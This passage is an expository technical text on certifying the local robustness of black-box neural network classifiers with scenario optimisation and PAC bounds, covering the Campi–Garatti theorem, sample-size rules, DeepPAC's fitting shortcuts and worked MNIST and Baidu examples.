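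Every constraint involves 785 coefficients and λ, so the programme contains about 500 million numbers. Storing them takes about 4 GB, not counting the solver's working copies, and the programme exhausted 10 GB of memory when Li and colleagues tried it. At ε = 0.01 it would need 1.4 million queries and 25 million constraints. A surrogate for an ImageNet classifier would have 150 million coefficients. This programme is therefore practical only for problems with few inputs and classes. DeepPAC instead solves smaller programmes by fitting each class separately and refining only the most important coefficients.

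### What the queries must supply

The fit needs a numerical score for every relevant class at every sampled input. If a service returns only a label, the analyst cannot fit a slope and can only run pass-or-fail tests.

Many services return probabilities instead of raw scores. If the probabilities come from softmax, the usual conversion, the difference between two raw scores can still be recovered, because it equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Rounding can prevent this. For example, a probability of 0.004 rounded to two decimals is zero, which has no logarithm.

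When a service returns a truncated list, as Baidu's does, a class may appear in some replies and not in others. Leaving out the samples where it is missing would be a mistake, because the rest represent only the part of the box where that class scores highly. If the service lists classes strictly by score, a missing class can't score higher than the last one listed. The analyst can use that last score in its place, which can only make the network look less robust than it is. Fitting a single surrogate to the largest score difference avoids most of the problem, since it needs only the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. If the correct class is missing from the list, the network has misclassified the input and the analyst has found an adversarial example.

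If the scores used in the minimax fit are rounded to two decimals, each can be off by up to 0.005, so each entry of Δ can be off by up to 0.01. Adding 0.01 to λ restores a valid margin. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a similar limit for LIME. With ten features and default settings, an error of δ in the model's outputs shifts the coefficients by at most about 14δ.

Rounding affects finite differences much more. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and Δ rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness in each pixel. Brightening one pixel by one step raises Δ by only 0.002, which rounding will usually erase, so the estimated slopes come out as zero. Brightening all the pixels by four steps raises Δ by 6.1. Random samples change all the pixels at once and typically change Δ by about 0.13, well above the rounding error.

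Some networks give random answers, for instance because they add noise as a defence. If the same input returns values of Δ that differ by 0.3, any surrogate misses at least one of them by 0.15 or more, so λ is at least 0.15. The theory still applies, because Campi and colleagues allow noisy outputs as long as the readings are independent. But the guarantee now concerns a new input together with a new answer, so a 1 per cent failure rate could mean that 1 per cent of the box always breaks the bound, or that every input breaks it one time in a hundred.

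The model must also stay the same throughout. Campi and colleagues assume that all the data, including the readings the band is meant to predict, come from one unchanging source. If the provider updates the network halfway through the queries, the surrogate is fitted to outputs from two networks and the bound applies to neither. If the update comes later, the bound applies only to the old network. Repeating the query at x̂ from time to time will reveal an update that changes the scores there, but not one that changes them only elsewhere in the box.

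## How a random sample bounds the error on unseen inputs

In the five-point example, the band missed 24 per cent of the interval. Calculating that share required the formula for max(0, x), which an analyst with only query access doesn't have. The scenario theorem gives an upper limit for the share using only the number of samples and the number of unknowns in the fit.

### One constraint for every input

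For a single wrong class, the ideal surrogate solves this problem:

minimise λ

subject to |c0 + c1x1 + … + cmxm − Δ(x)| ≤ λ, for every x in B(x̂, r).

There are infinitely many constraints, one for each input, and checking each takes a query. The scenario programme enforces only the constraints at K random inputs, so it is the minimax fit from the previous section.

The violation probability V of a fitted surrogate is the probability that a new input, drawn in the same way as the sample, breaks the constraint. If the draws are uniform, V is the fraction of the box's volume on which the band misses Δ. It was 0.24 in the five-point example. A different five points would have given a different band and a different V, so V is random, and the theorem describes how large it is likely to be.

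V measures how often the constraint fails, but not by how much. Calafiore and Campi illustrate this with a problem in which the variable must be at least a million for one in a million values of the random parameter, and at least zero for the rest. The smallest value that always satisfies the constraint is a million, but if the constraint is allowed to fail with probability slightly above one in a million, the solution can be zero.

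The theorem applies only to convex problems. This problem is convex even though a network's scores generally are far from it, because the unknowns are the coefficients and λ, while x is fixed within each constraint. For example, if a query at x = 0.3 returns Δ = −0.7, the constraint is |c0 + 0.3c1 + 0.7| ≤ λ. The points that satisfy it fill a wedge between two planes in the space of c0, c1 and λ. The wedge is convex, meaning that if two points satisfy the constraint, so does every point on the line segment between them. The network affects only the number −0.7, which changes the wedge's position, so the wedge is convex however jagged the network is.

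Calafiore and Campi's theorem requires convexity only in the unknowns and allows any dependence on the random parameter, so it needs no assumption about the network. It would no longer apply if the surrogate's coefficients entered non-linearly, for instance if the surrogate were a small neural network. The surrogate can include squares or products of the inputs, since the coefficients still enter linearly, but each added term is one more unknown.

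In a joint fit for all wrong classes, the inequalities from one sampled input count as a single constraint, because they come from one draw and the set of solutions that satisfy them all is still convex.

### The scenario theorem

Let d be the number of decision variables. A single surrogate has m slopes, a constant and λ, so d = m + 2. A joint fit for all wrong classes has d = (m + 1)(n − 1) + 1. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that

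P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(K, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(K−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from K. The right-hand side is the probability that a coin which lands heads with probability ε shows fewer than d heads in K tosses. To plan an experiment, the analyst picks ε and η and increases K until the sum is at most η. With d = 1 the sum is just (1 − ε)^K, the formula behind the clean run of 688 inputs.

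The number of input dimensions affects the required sample size only through d. A regular grid with only two values per pixel would need 2^784 points, or about 10^236, for an MNIST digit, which is far too many to query.

Campi and Garatti give an example that is the surrogate problem with one input. They draw 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown distribution and find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip's three variables are the slope and height of its centre line and its half-width. With d = 3, K = 1,650 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 10⁻⁵, so with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ the strip contains at least 99 per cent of the distribution. If each point is an input drawn uniformly from an interval and the network's score difference at that input, then with the same confidence the strip contains the score difference on at least 99 per cent of the interval.

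A random sample of 1,650 queries can support a claim about infinitely many inputs, even when nothing is known about the function between the sampled points. Campi and colleagues explain that one can always invent a function that matches the sampled values and strays elsewhere, but if that had been the real function, the sample would probably have included inputs where it strays.

### Proof when exactly d samples support the solution

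A support constraint is one whose removal changes the solution, and the five-point fit had three. Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex problem in d variables never has more than d. A compact version of their argument uses Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 1 points in a space of d − 1 dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. (The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex set that contains it.)

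Suppose a problem had d + 1 support constraints. Removing any one of them gives a better solution that violates only the removed constraint. These d + 1 solutions can be moved towards the original one until they all have the same objective value, still slightly better than the original. By convexity, each still satisfies every constraint except possibly the one removed to obtain it. They now lie in a flat space of d − 1 dimensions, so they can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The members of each group satisfy the constraints removed for the other group. A point in both hulls therefore satisfies all the constraints and has a better value than the optimum, which is impossible.

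Campi and Garatti first treat fully supported problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability 1 whenever there are at least d samples. Among m samples, where m now stands for any number from d upwards, exactly one of the C(m, d) possible groups of d samples supports the solution. Since the samples are drawn independently from one distribution, each group has the same probability of supporting the solution, 1/C(m, d).

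There is a second way to calculate this probability. The first d samples support the solution exactly when the fit to those d alone already satisfies the constraints of the other m − d. If the fit to the first d has violation probability α, the others all satisfy it with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Averaging over the possible values of α gives

average of (1 − α)^(m−d) = 1/C(m, d), for every m ≥ d.

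These averages are the moments of 1 − α, which determine its distribution because it lies between 0 and 1. The violation is therefore at most α with probability α^d. For example, a strip fitted to just three points misses at most half of the distribution with probability (1/2)³, or one in eight. This holds whatever process produced the points, as long as the problem is fully supported.

With K samples, the event V > ε splits into C(K, d) cases, one for each group that could support the solution. In each case, a fit to d samples has a violation α above ε and yet all of the other K − d samples satisfy it. The density that corresponds to α^d is d·α^(d−1), so adding up the cases gives

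P(V > ε) = C(K, d) × the integral of (1 − α)^(K−d) · d·α^(d−1) over α from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem, so the theorem holds with equality for fully supported problems. For these problems, V has the same distribution as the d-th smallest of K independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, since that number exceeds ε exactly when fewer than d of the K are at most ε.

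### Problems with fewer support constraints

Many problems have fewer than d support constraints. Campi and Garatti give the example of finding the smallest disc that contains a set of points. The disc has three variables, two for its centre and one for its radius, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter can be enough to determine it. Several groups of d samples can then give the same solution, so the groups no longer divide the possibilities into separate cases.

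*Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) handles the case where fewer than d samples support the solution by giving each sample a random label between 0 and 1. If only s samples support the solution, the d − s other samples with the highest labels are counted as supporting too. A new draw counts as a violation if the fit violates its constraint, or if its label is high enough to displace one of the added samples. This modified problem always has exactly d supporting samples, so the exact formula applies to it. Its violations include all the true ones and some harmless draws, so its violation probability is at least V, and the formula gives an upper bound for V.

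Campi and Garatti reach the same bound geometrically. They grow a ball around the solution until it touches d constraints, and count a new constraint as violated if any point of the ball violates it. This includes every constraint that the solution itself violates, so an upper bound for the ball also holds for the solution.

Both arguments need more work when the solution depends on the samples collectively but on none of them individually. If Δ is exactly affine in the box, every sampled value lies on the surrogate and λ = 0. With plenty of samples, removing any one changes nothing, so there are no support constraints, yet removing all of them would change the solution. Campi and Garatti handle such cases by "heating" the problem, or shifting every constraint by a small random amount. For a surrogate, each queried score and each margin shifts slightly. The shifts remove the coincidences,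 so the bound holds for the heated problem, and Campi and Garatti show that it still holds in the limit as the shifts shrink to zero. The last step requires the set of feasible solutions to have an interior, which is always true for a surrogate fit because increasing λ loosens every constraint at once.

### How the required sample size fell

Calafiore and Campi's first result, from 2005, bounded only the average violation. If we draw K + 1 inputs and leave each one out in turn, the fit to the remaining K can violate the omitted constraint only if that constraint is a support constraint of the full problem, and at most d of the constraints are. The average violation is therefore at most d/(K + 1). Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, then gives the requirement K ≥ d/(εη) − 1. This takes a very large number of samples when η is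 small, since making η ten times smaller requires about ten times as many.

In 2006 the same two researchers proved that P(V > ε) is at most C(K, d)(1 − ε)^(K−d). Campi and colleagues explain why. At most d samples determine the band, so there are at most C(K, d) candidate bands. If a candidate misses more than a fraction ε of the distribution, the probability that the other K − d samples all fall inside it is below (1 − ε)^(K−d). The bound is loose because it treats every candidate as if it missed barely more than ε. The 2008 proof shows that fits to only d samples usually miss much more than that, so they would seldom contain all the other samples. In the strip example, the 2006 formula gives an upper bound of 48.4 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

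Calafiore derived a simpler formula for the sample size. Write s for d − 1. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on the tails of coin-tossing probabilities, the sum in the theorem is at most exp(−(Kε − s)²/(2Kε)) whenever Kε ≥ s. This is at most η if

(Kε − s)²/(2Kε) ≥ ln(1/η).

Expanding the square turns the left-hand side into Kε/2 − s + s²/(2Kε), which is at least Kε/2 − s. It is therefore enough that K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + d − 1). Li and colleagues use the slightly larger value

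K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + d).

The table compares the four requirements at ε = 0.01.

| Requirement | d = 10, η = 10⁻⁵ | d = 4, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation (2005) | 99,999,999 | 399,999 |
| Count of candidate solutions (2006) | 8,675 | 3,639 |
| Exact sum (2008) | 2,942 | 1,302 |
| Simple rule, with d | 4,303 | 2,182 |

The 2008 sum requires fewer samples than the 2006 bound, and the proportional difference grows as ε shrinks. For d = 10 and η = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti report that the sum requires 285 samples at ε = 0.1, about half the 579 that the bound requires. At ε = 0.01, the sum requires about a third as many as the bound.

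The simple rule is convenient, but when d is large it requires about 2d/ε samples, while the exact sum requires only slightly more than d/ε. For the joint fit to an MNIST digit, with d = 7,066 and η = 0.001, the exact sum reduces the requirement from 35,365 samples to about 18,200 at ε = 0.4, and from 1.4 million to about 733,000 at ε = 0.01. An ordinary solver still can't handle anywhere near 733,000 samples.

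### Interval predictor models

Campi and colleagues define an interval predictor model as a rule that assigns each input an interval instead of a single value. Its reliability is the probability that the interval contains the output, or 1 − V. A surrogate with its margin λ is one such model. Their setting includes noise-free functions of the input as a special case.

Reliability is an average over inputs. With a deterministic network, the interval at a particular photograph either contains the score difference or doesn't, so a reliability of 99 per cent isn't the chance that this particular interval is right.

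The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a large violation, and for some problems the true probability is much lower. Garatti, Campi and Carè (2019) proved in *On a class of interval predictor models with universal reliability* that minimax bands have no such gap when the data and the fitted functions meet two conditions. These fits are then fully supported, so the violation has exactly the distribution that the sum describes. Its average is exactly d/(K + 1), which Calafiore and Campi had found as an upper limit in 2005. The distribution is universal, meaning it doesn't depend on what process generated the data or which functions make up the fitted curve.

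In their example, they fit a polynomial with seven coefficients to 250 noisy points, so d = 8. The band contains at least 90 per cent of the distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, and 96.8 per cent on average. Because the distribution of the band's coverage is known exactly, they can also give an upper limit of 99.6 per cent with the same confidence. Replacing the powers of x with sines and cosines narrowed the band by 29 per cent but left all these figures unchanged, because reliability depends only on the number of coefficients and the number of samples.

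Only half of this result applies automatically to a neural network. Garatti and colleagues assume that inputs and outputs have a joint density, which means roughly that the output for a given input is spread over a range of values. Without this assumption, a sample that doesn't support the fit could lie exactly on the edge of the band, or a curve determined by a few samples could pass exactly through all the others. A deterministic network has only one output for each input, so its input-output pairs lie on a surface of zero volume and have no joint density.

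ReLU networks can produce the second coincidence. If the box lies within one linear region, the surrogate is exact and V is always 0, so the average violation is 0 rather than d/(K + 1). Suppose instead that Δ has one input and is affine on the first 99.9 per cent of the interval, with a kink before the final 0.1 per cent. A sample of 1,650 inputs misses the final stretch about 19 per cent of the time, and the fit then has λ = 0 and V exactly 0.001. The universal distribution gives no single value a positive probability, so it cannot describe V here.

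The inequality still holds in these cases, because Campi and Garatti's proof covers problems that are not fully supported and assumes no density. The analyst loses only the exact figures and the upper limit on reliability. Even those still hold for some deterministic functions, such as Δ = x² on an interval. In that example, with probability one, the minimax line has exactly three samples on the edges of its band and all three support it, so the exact distribution applies. For a general network, this would need a separate proof.

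### Conditions for the theorem

The theorem has four conditions. An analyst can break the first two without noticing any sign of it in the fit.

The K inputs must be independent draws from one distribution. If a faulty random-number generator repeats the same input 1,650 times, a surrogate that is right at that input satisfies every constraint with λ = 0. The formula would still give 99 per cent coverage, even though the surrogate could be wrong everywhere else. Dependence is milder when a sampler moves through the box in small steps, so that each input resembles the one before it. Campi and colleagues give a weaker bound for sequences in which only draws within a few steps of each other are dependent. With d = 3, ε = 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁵, this bound requires about 7,250 draws if neighbouring draws are dependent, compared with about 3,400 under their bound for independent draws, which is itself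 looser than the exact sum.

The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution that produced the sample. If all the draws for max(0, x) come from the interval between −1 and 0, the fit is a constant zero with λ = 0. Its violation probability is zero for further draws from that interval, but 1/2 for uniform draws from −1 to 1. Calafiore and Campi note that the distribution need not be known, which helps when the data are field observations. An analyst who queries a network chooses the distribution and has to name it when stating the result.

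The sample size and the form of the surrogate must be fixed in advance. Suppose someone draws 1,000 separate samples, fits a band to each with η = 0.001, and reports the narrowest. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 guarantees is false can be as high as 63 per cent. The narrowest band is also a suspect choice, because a sample that misses the places where the surrogate fits badly produces a small λ. Extending one sample step by step and stopping when λ looks convenient is a similar error.

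The remedy is to add up the failure probabilities of all the results the analyst might choose from. To try five sample sizes with a total failure probability of 0.001, an analyst can use η = 0.0002 for each. By the simple rule with d = 4 and ε = 0.01, the smallest of the five samples must then have 2,504 inputs instead of 2,182. Garatti and colleagues use the same method to choose between types of curve. In their example, choosing the best of 100 candidate models requires 309 observations instead of 250.

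The bound requires every sample of constraints to have a solution. Campi and Garatti remarked, without proof, that it also holds when some samples have no solution, if one counts only the failures of solutions that exist. Calafiore found a counterexample in which the task is to minimise a single variable, and each random constraint requires it, with equal probability, either to be at least 1 or to lie between −2 and −1. Two constraints contradict each other half the time. Otherwise they agree, a solution exists, and a new constraint breaks it with probability 0.5. For ε = 0.4, the probability of finding a solution whose violation probability exceeds ε is therefore 0.5, but the formula with d = 1 and K = 2 gives a bound of only 0.6² = 0.36.

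The formula fails because the problem has two support constraints but only one variable. The two constraints contradict each other, so removing either one makes the problem solvable. Calafiore proved that contradictory problems can have up to d + 1 support constraints, and that adding one more term to the sum restores the bound. Surrogate fits don't need the extra term because their sampled constraints can never contradict each other: any coefficients satisfy all of them if λ is large enough.

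The last condition is a tie-break rule, which picks one solution when several have the same smallest λ. For a single surrogate, ties are rare. Garatti and colleagues prove that the minimax fit is unique with probability 1 once there are at least as many samples as coefficients. The result's only condition on the inputs is that they have a density, which uniform sampling satisfies. The proof assumes that the coefficients are unbounded, so a tie remains possible if a coefficient reaches one of the limits that Li and colleagues impose.

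The joint fit for several classes usually has more than one optimal solution, because all the surrogates share one λ and the class that is hardest to fit determines it. The surrogates of the other classes can then vary within their bands without changing λ. If which of these solutions the solver returns depends on the starting point or the order of the data, removing any sample might change the coefficients. All K samples could then be support constraints, and the proof would fail because it requires at most d.

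Campi and Garatti break ties by taking the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared unknowns. Calafiore and Campi offer the alternative of minimising the first unknown among the tied solutions, then the second, and so on. Either rule requires solving at least one more optimisation problem after finding λ. The older theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis needs no tie-break rule because its bounds hold for every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints. Calafiore and Campi point out that this generality can make the bounds more conservative, and that the theory doesn't cover every convex problem.

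## From an error bound to a verdict on robustness

The scenario theorem limits the share of the box on which Δ falls outside the band. But Δ can stay inside a narrow band while the network misclassifies many inputs, so a verdict on robustness also depends on where the band lies. If the band's upper edge, the surrogate plus λ, is negative throughout the box, the network correctly classifies every input in the box for which Δ lies inside the band.

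### PAC models and PAC-model robustness

Write Δ̃ for the surrogate, with one affine function Δ̃_i for each wrong class i. Li and colleagues call Δ̃ a PAC model of Δ on the box, for given η, ε and λ, if with confidence 1 − η

P(|Δ̃_i(x) − Δ_i(x)| ≤ λ for every wrong class i) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x is a random input from the box. The network is PAC-model robust in the box if it has a PAC model such that

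Δ̃_i(x) + λ < 0, for every wrong class i and every x in B(x̂, r).

For a verdict of robustness, the upper edge of the band must be negative everywhere in the box, even though the band may miss Δ on a fraction ε of it. The minimax fit supplies the PAC model if the sample is large enough. Checking the upper edge then takes no further queries to the network, because the surrogate is a known formula.

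### The largest value over a box

Each coordinate of x appears in its own term of the surrogate, so the analyst can maximise the terms separately. If the slope c_ij is positive, x_j moves up to x̂_j + r, and if it is negative, x_j moves down to x̂_j − r. Either way the surrogate rises by r|c_ij|. Its maximum is therefore

Δ̃_i(x̂) + r‖c_i‖₁,

where ‖c_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, leaving out the constant c_i0. The test passes if this maximum plus λ is negative for every wrong class. For an MNIST digit that takes nine sums of 784 terms, although the box has 2^784 corners.

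As in the earlier single-neuron example, random inputs rarely come near this maximum. The test therefore examines a far more extreme input than any in the sample, though the surrogate may be inaccurate there.

Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255, so part of the box may not correspond to any picture. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, adjusts each pixel's contribution for these limits. For example, a black pixel with a negative slope contributes nothing because it can't get any darker. An analyst who maximises over only the valid part of the box must also draw the samples from that part. If 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are black, valid pictures fill at most 1/2^600 of the box, and a bound that holds on 99 per cent of the box could fail on every valid picture.

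### A network with two inputs

Li and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes. The centre is (0, 0), which the network assigns to class 1, and the radius is 1. With the weights in their diagram, the score difference works out as

Δ(x) = 6·max(0, 3x1 − 10x2 − 9) − 24.

The second hidden neuron has no effect, because its input is negative throughout the square. Δ equals −24 on 14/15 of the square and rises to 0 at the corner (1, −1), where the two classes tie. A tie counts as an adversarial example, so the network is not locally robust.

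The fit has four unknowns, and for ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001 the simple sample-size rule requires 2,182 inputs. Li and colleagues' fit gave

Δ̃(x) = −22.405 + 2.800x1 − 9.095x2, with λ = 9.821.

The slope is positive for x1 and negative for x2, so the maximum is at (1, −1). Its value is −22.405 + 2.800 + 9.095 = −10.51. Adding λ gives −0.69, so the test passes narrowly.

| Input | Δ | Surrogate | Surrogate + λ |
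|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −24 | −22.41 | −12.58 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −10.51 | −0.69 |
| (−1, 1) | −24 | −34.30 | −24.48 |

At both corners in the table, Δ lies above the band's upper edge. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the band to miss Δ on up to 1 per cent of the square. The formula for Δ shows that it does so on about 0.14 per cent. If the analyst could enforce the constraint at every input, λ would be about 10.15, the upper edge would reach exactly 0 at (1, −1), and the test would fail. The test passed because no sampled input was close enough to that corner to push λ up.

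The earlier version of the paper has the same example with a constant of −10.405 instead of −22.405, so Δ is 12 higher everywhere. That network misclassifies 1/60 of the square, and Δ reaches 12 at (1, −1). With ε = 0.4, the rule requires only 55 samples. The upper edge of the fit to those samples peaked at −1.56, so the test passed. The verdict was correct, since 1/60 is far below 0.4, but it is of little use. With ε = 0.01 and 2,182 samples, the upper edge peaked at 11.31 and the test failed, as it should, since the network misclassifies more than 1 per cent of the square.

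### What a pass implies

Li and colleagues prove that PAC-model robustness implies PAC robustness with the same ε and η. Let G be the set of inputs in the box at which the band contains Δ. For every x in G and every wrong class i,

Δ_i(x) ≤ Δ̃_i(x) + λ < 0.

The first inequality holds because x is in G, and the second because the upper edge is negative everywhere. The network therefore classifies every input in G correctly. A random input falls in G with probability at least 1 − ε, so P(Δ(x) < 0) ≥ 1 − ε. These steps add no further chance of error, so the confidence remains 1 − η.

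A pass therefore shows that the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the box. The network may give any answer on the rest, and the result doesn't show where those inputs are. In the two-input example the only exception was a single point, but another network could pass the same test and misclassify almost 1 per cent of its box.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), which applies scenario optimisation to systems under random disturbance, states more exactly what the confidence means. Over random draws of the sample, the statement "if the test passes, the property holds" is true with at least the stated confidence. The statement is automatically true when the test fails, so the confidence is not the probability that a network which has passed is PAC robust. If someone tests 10,000 networks at η = 0.001 and none of them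 is PAC robust, up to ten could still pass on average, and all of those passes would be wrong.

As defined, PAC-model robustness adds very little to PAC robustness. Li and colleagues describe it as stronger, and *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which adapts the method to models that predict where pedestrians will walk, calls it "far stronger" because a fitted model supports the verdict. But the definition requires only that some PAC model passes, and that model can be a constant, since constant functions are affine. For the toy classifier at radius 0.12, the band of half-width λ = 0.925 around the constant −0.935 contains Δ_B on 99.7 per cent of the box, and its upper edge is −0.01 everywhere. The toy classifier is therefore PAC-model robust at ε = 0.01, even though it has adversarial examples.

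The practical difference comes from fitting the slopes. For a single wrong class, the minimax constant lies halfway between the largest and smallest sampled values, and λ is half the distance between them. The constant plus λ is therefore the largest sampled value, so a test with a fitted constant passes exactly when the network classifies every sampled input correctly, as in ordinary pass-or-fail testing. A minimax fit with slopes recovers the toy classifier's Δ_B exactly, with λ = 0 and a maximum of +0.06, so the test fails.

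### Three possible outcomes

Zhang and colleagues' tool returns YES if the test passes. If it fails, the tool looks for a real counterexample among the sampled inputs and at the surrogate's maximum. It returns NO if it finds one and UNKNOWN otherwise.

The maximising input is a natural candidate for an adversarial example, and checking it takes one query per wrong class. Li and colleagues tried this on Baidu's image-recognition service. They used a picture of a dandelion, which the service scored 0.758 for "dandelion" and 0.600 for "sky", and a radius of 5/255. After 49,600 queries, the robustness test failed. The maximising input scored 0.791 for "sky" and 0.621 for "dandelion", so it was a real adversarial example.

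The maximising input changes every pixel, but many of those changes may be unnecessary. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues kept only the changes that contributed most to the surrogate. For six MNIST networks, changing between 32 and 57 per cent of the pixels was enough to produce an adversarial example.

A NO verdict is conclusive whatever ε and η are, because it rests on an actual adversarial example. It refutes local robustness but not PAC robustness, since we can't tell from one adversarial example how much of the box is bad. The verdict also depends on which labels count as wrong. Baidu's service can return both "dandelion" and "plant" for the same picture, and Li and colleagues suggest that future tests might require the combined score of all correct labels to exceed a threshold.

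An UNKNOWN outcome may only mean that λ is large. In the earlier example with Δ(x) = −0.2 − max(0, x) and r = 1, a query at the maximising input returns −0.2, so the outcome is UNKNOWN although the network is robust. Drawing more samples for the same fit won't help, because extra constraints can't lower λ. A smaller radius or a surrogate with more terms might help, though the extra terms require more queries. But there may also be an adversarial example at an unqueried input. Zhang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on two of their four models and found no adversarial example in any UNKNOWN case, which suggests that the margin often caused the outcome but doesn't prove those cases robust.

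Zhang and colleagues don't look for a counterexample after a YES, because finding one would not contradict the verdict. This is logically correct, but anyone who also cares about local robustness should make the extra query to check for one. In the two-input example, it would have revealed the tie at (1, −1). Li and colleagues point out that in the earlier version of that example, the maximising input is a real counterexample even though the test at ε = 0.4 had passed.

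### Searching for the largest radius

Analysts often want the largest radius at which a network passes. Li and colleagues find it by binary search. They test a radius in the middle of the remaining range, then continue in the upper half if the network passes or the lower half if it fails. When the radius is a whole number of brightness steps from 1 to 255, this takes eight tests.

When an analyst runs several tests, the probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This rule, called the union bound, also applies when an analyst tries several sample sizes. For eight tests with η = 0.001 each, the sum is 0.008, so the confidence that all eight guarantees hold is at least 99.2 per cent. To keep the joint confidence at 99.9 per cent, the analyst can set η = 0.000125 for each test. This adds relatively few samples, because the sample size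 depends on the logarithm of 1/η. At ε = 0.01, the simple rule requires about 416 more samples per test, which would raise the two-input example from 2,182 to 2,598.

This calculation requires fresh samples for every test. An analyst could save queries by reusing the same random perturbations, scaled to each new radius, but the same draws would then determine both which radius is tested next and whether it passes. The union bound would therefore have to cover all 255 radii the search might have reached, and the guaranteed confidence would fall to 74.5 per cent.

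Binary search also assumes that a network robust at one radius is robust at every smaller radius. This holds for local robustness, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one, but it can fail for PAC robustness. PAC robustness allows errors in a fraction ε of the box, and that fraction can cover most or all of a smaller box. With 784 inputs, shrinking the radius by 1 per cent leaves a box with 0.04 per cent of the original volume, so a pass at ε = 0.01 doesn't rule out errors throughout almost all of that smaller box. The reported radius is one at which the network passed, and the guarantee applies only to the box of that radius.

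### Batches of images

The same reasoning applies to tests on many images. With 100 images, one test each and η = 0.001, all the guarantees hold jointly with at least 90 per cent confidence. If every image needs a radius search of eight tests, there are 800 tests, and the union bound gives a joint confidence of only at least 20 per cent. Setting η = 0.00000125 restores a joint confidence of 99.9 per cent and adds about 1,337 samples to each test at ε = 0.01. The error rates don't add up across images, because each ε refers to a different image's box.

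A few false verdicts may be tolerable in a summary of the whole batch. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports an "approximate certified test set accuracy", the share of test images that its procedure classifies correctly and certifies. Each certificate has a small chance of being false, and the share changed little when the allowed chance was varied.

If the samples for different images are independent, the chance of two or more false passes among 100 images at η = 0.001 is below 0.5 per cent. An analyst who gets 60 passes can therefore claim, with at least 99.5 per cent confidence, that at least 59 of those images are each correctly classified on at least 99 per cent of its box. The analyst can't tell which pass, if any, is false.

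## Reducing the number of queries and certifying with fresh samples

At ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the joint fit to an MNIST digit needs about 1.41 million queries under the simple rule. Li and colleagues' tool DeepPAC uses less than a hundredth of that by fitting fewer coefficients at a time. These shortcuts weaken the joint guarantee, so DeepPAC then measures the margin again on inputs not used in the fit. This final measurement works for any surrogate, affine or not.

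### One fit per class

DeepPAC fits the surrogate for each wrong class in its own linear programme. Every query returns the scores for all classes, so the nine programmes for a digit can share one sample. Each programme has 786 unknowns, compared with 7,066 in the joint programme.

This saves memory but not queries. Suppose each surrogate stays within its own margin on at least 1 − ε of the box, with confidence 1 − η. Different surrogates may fail in different parts of the box, so together the n − 1 surrogates may fail on up to (n − 1)ε of it, and the chance of a misleading sample may be as high as (n − 1)η. For a digit (n = 10) at ε = 0.01, that allows failure on 9 per cent of the box. With 1,000 classes the limit exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative. Requiring ε/9 and η/9 from each fit would restore the joint guarantee for the digit, but it would take 1.43 million samples, slightly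 more than the joint programme.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) states the same addition rule for any set of guarantees computed from one sample. The shares need not be equal, so an analyst could give more of ε to a class that is hard to fit. Calafiore also shows that products can replace the sums when the errors are independent. Score differences all contain the score of the correct class, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Even if they were, the product would only lower the limit for nine classes from 9 to 8.6 per cent.

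When there are many classes, DeepPAC can instead fit one surrogate to the untargeted score difference, which is the best other score minus the correct score:

Δ_u(x) = max f_i(x) − f_ℓ(x), with the maximum over every i other than ℓ.

Li and colleagues print the opposite sign, which would make Δ_u positive for a correct answer and reverse the robustness test. With a single surrogate, there are no failures to add up, but taking the maximum adds the kinks described earlier.

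### Refitting only the largest coefficients

A full fit for one class of an MNIST digit still needs 158,582 samples under the simple rule. Focused learning reduces this number by fitting in two stages. DeepPAC first roughly estimates all the coefficients from a small sample, using a linear programme or, for large images, least squares. It then picks the κ coefficients with the largest absolute values, draws a new sample of K inputs, and refits only those coefficients and λ. The other coefficients keep their first-stage values.

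The refit has κ + 1 unknowns, so the simple rule becomes

κ ≤ Kε/2 − ln(1/η) − 1.

With K = 8,000, the right-hand side is 40 − 6.9 − 1 = 32.1, which allows 32 of the 785 coefficients. The exact sum would allow a little over 50. In this setting, Li and colleagues used another 2,000 samples for the rough fit, bringing the total to 10,000.

The rough fit has no useful guarantee of its own, because with 786 unknowns and 2,000 samples, its band could miss 39 per cent of the box on average. The new samples must be independent of the first 2,000, because those determined which coefficients to refit and the values at which to fix the rest.

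λ includes any error from the other 753 coefficients. Focused learning therefore suits a network whose output depends mostly on a few pixels. If all 784 slopes were equally steep, the 32 refitted ones would account for only 4 per cent of the total.

### Splitting an image into grids

For an ImageNet photograph, even a single full surrogate would need 30 million samples by the simple rule. DeepPAC starts with fewer coefficients by making neighbouring pixels share them. It divides the picture into a 32 × 32 grid of squares, each 7 × 7 pixels, and gives each square one slope per colour channel (red, green and blue). This reduces the number of slopes from 150,528 to 3,072.

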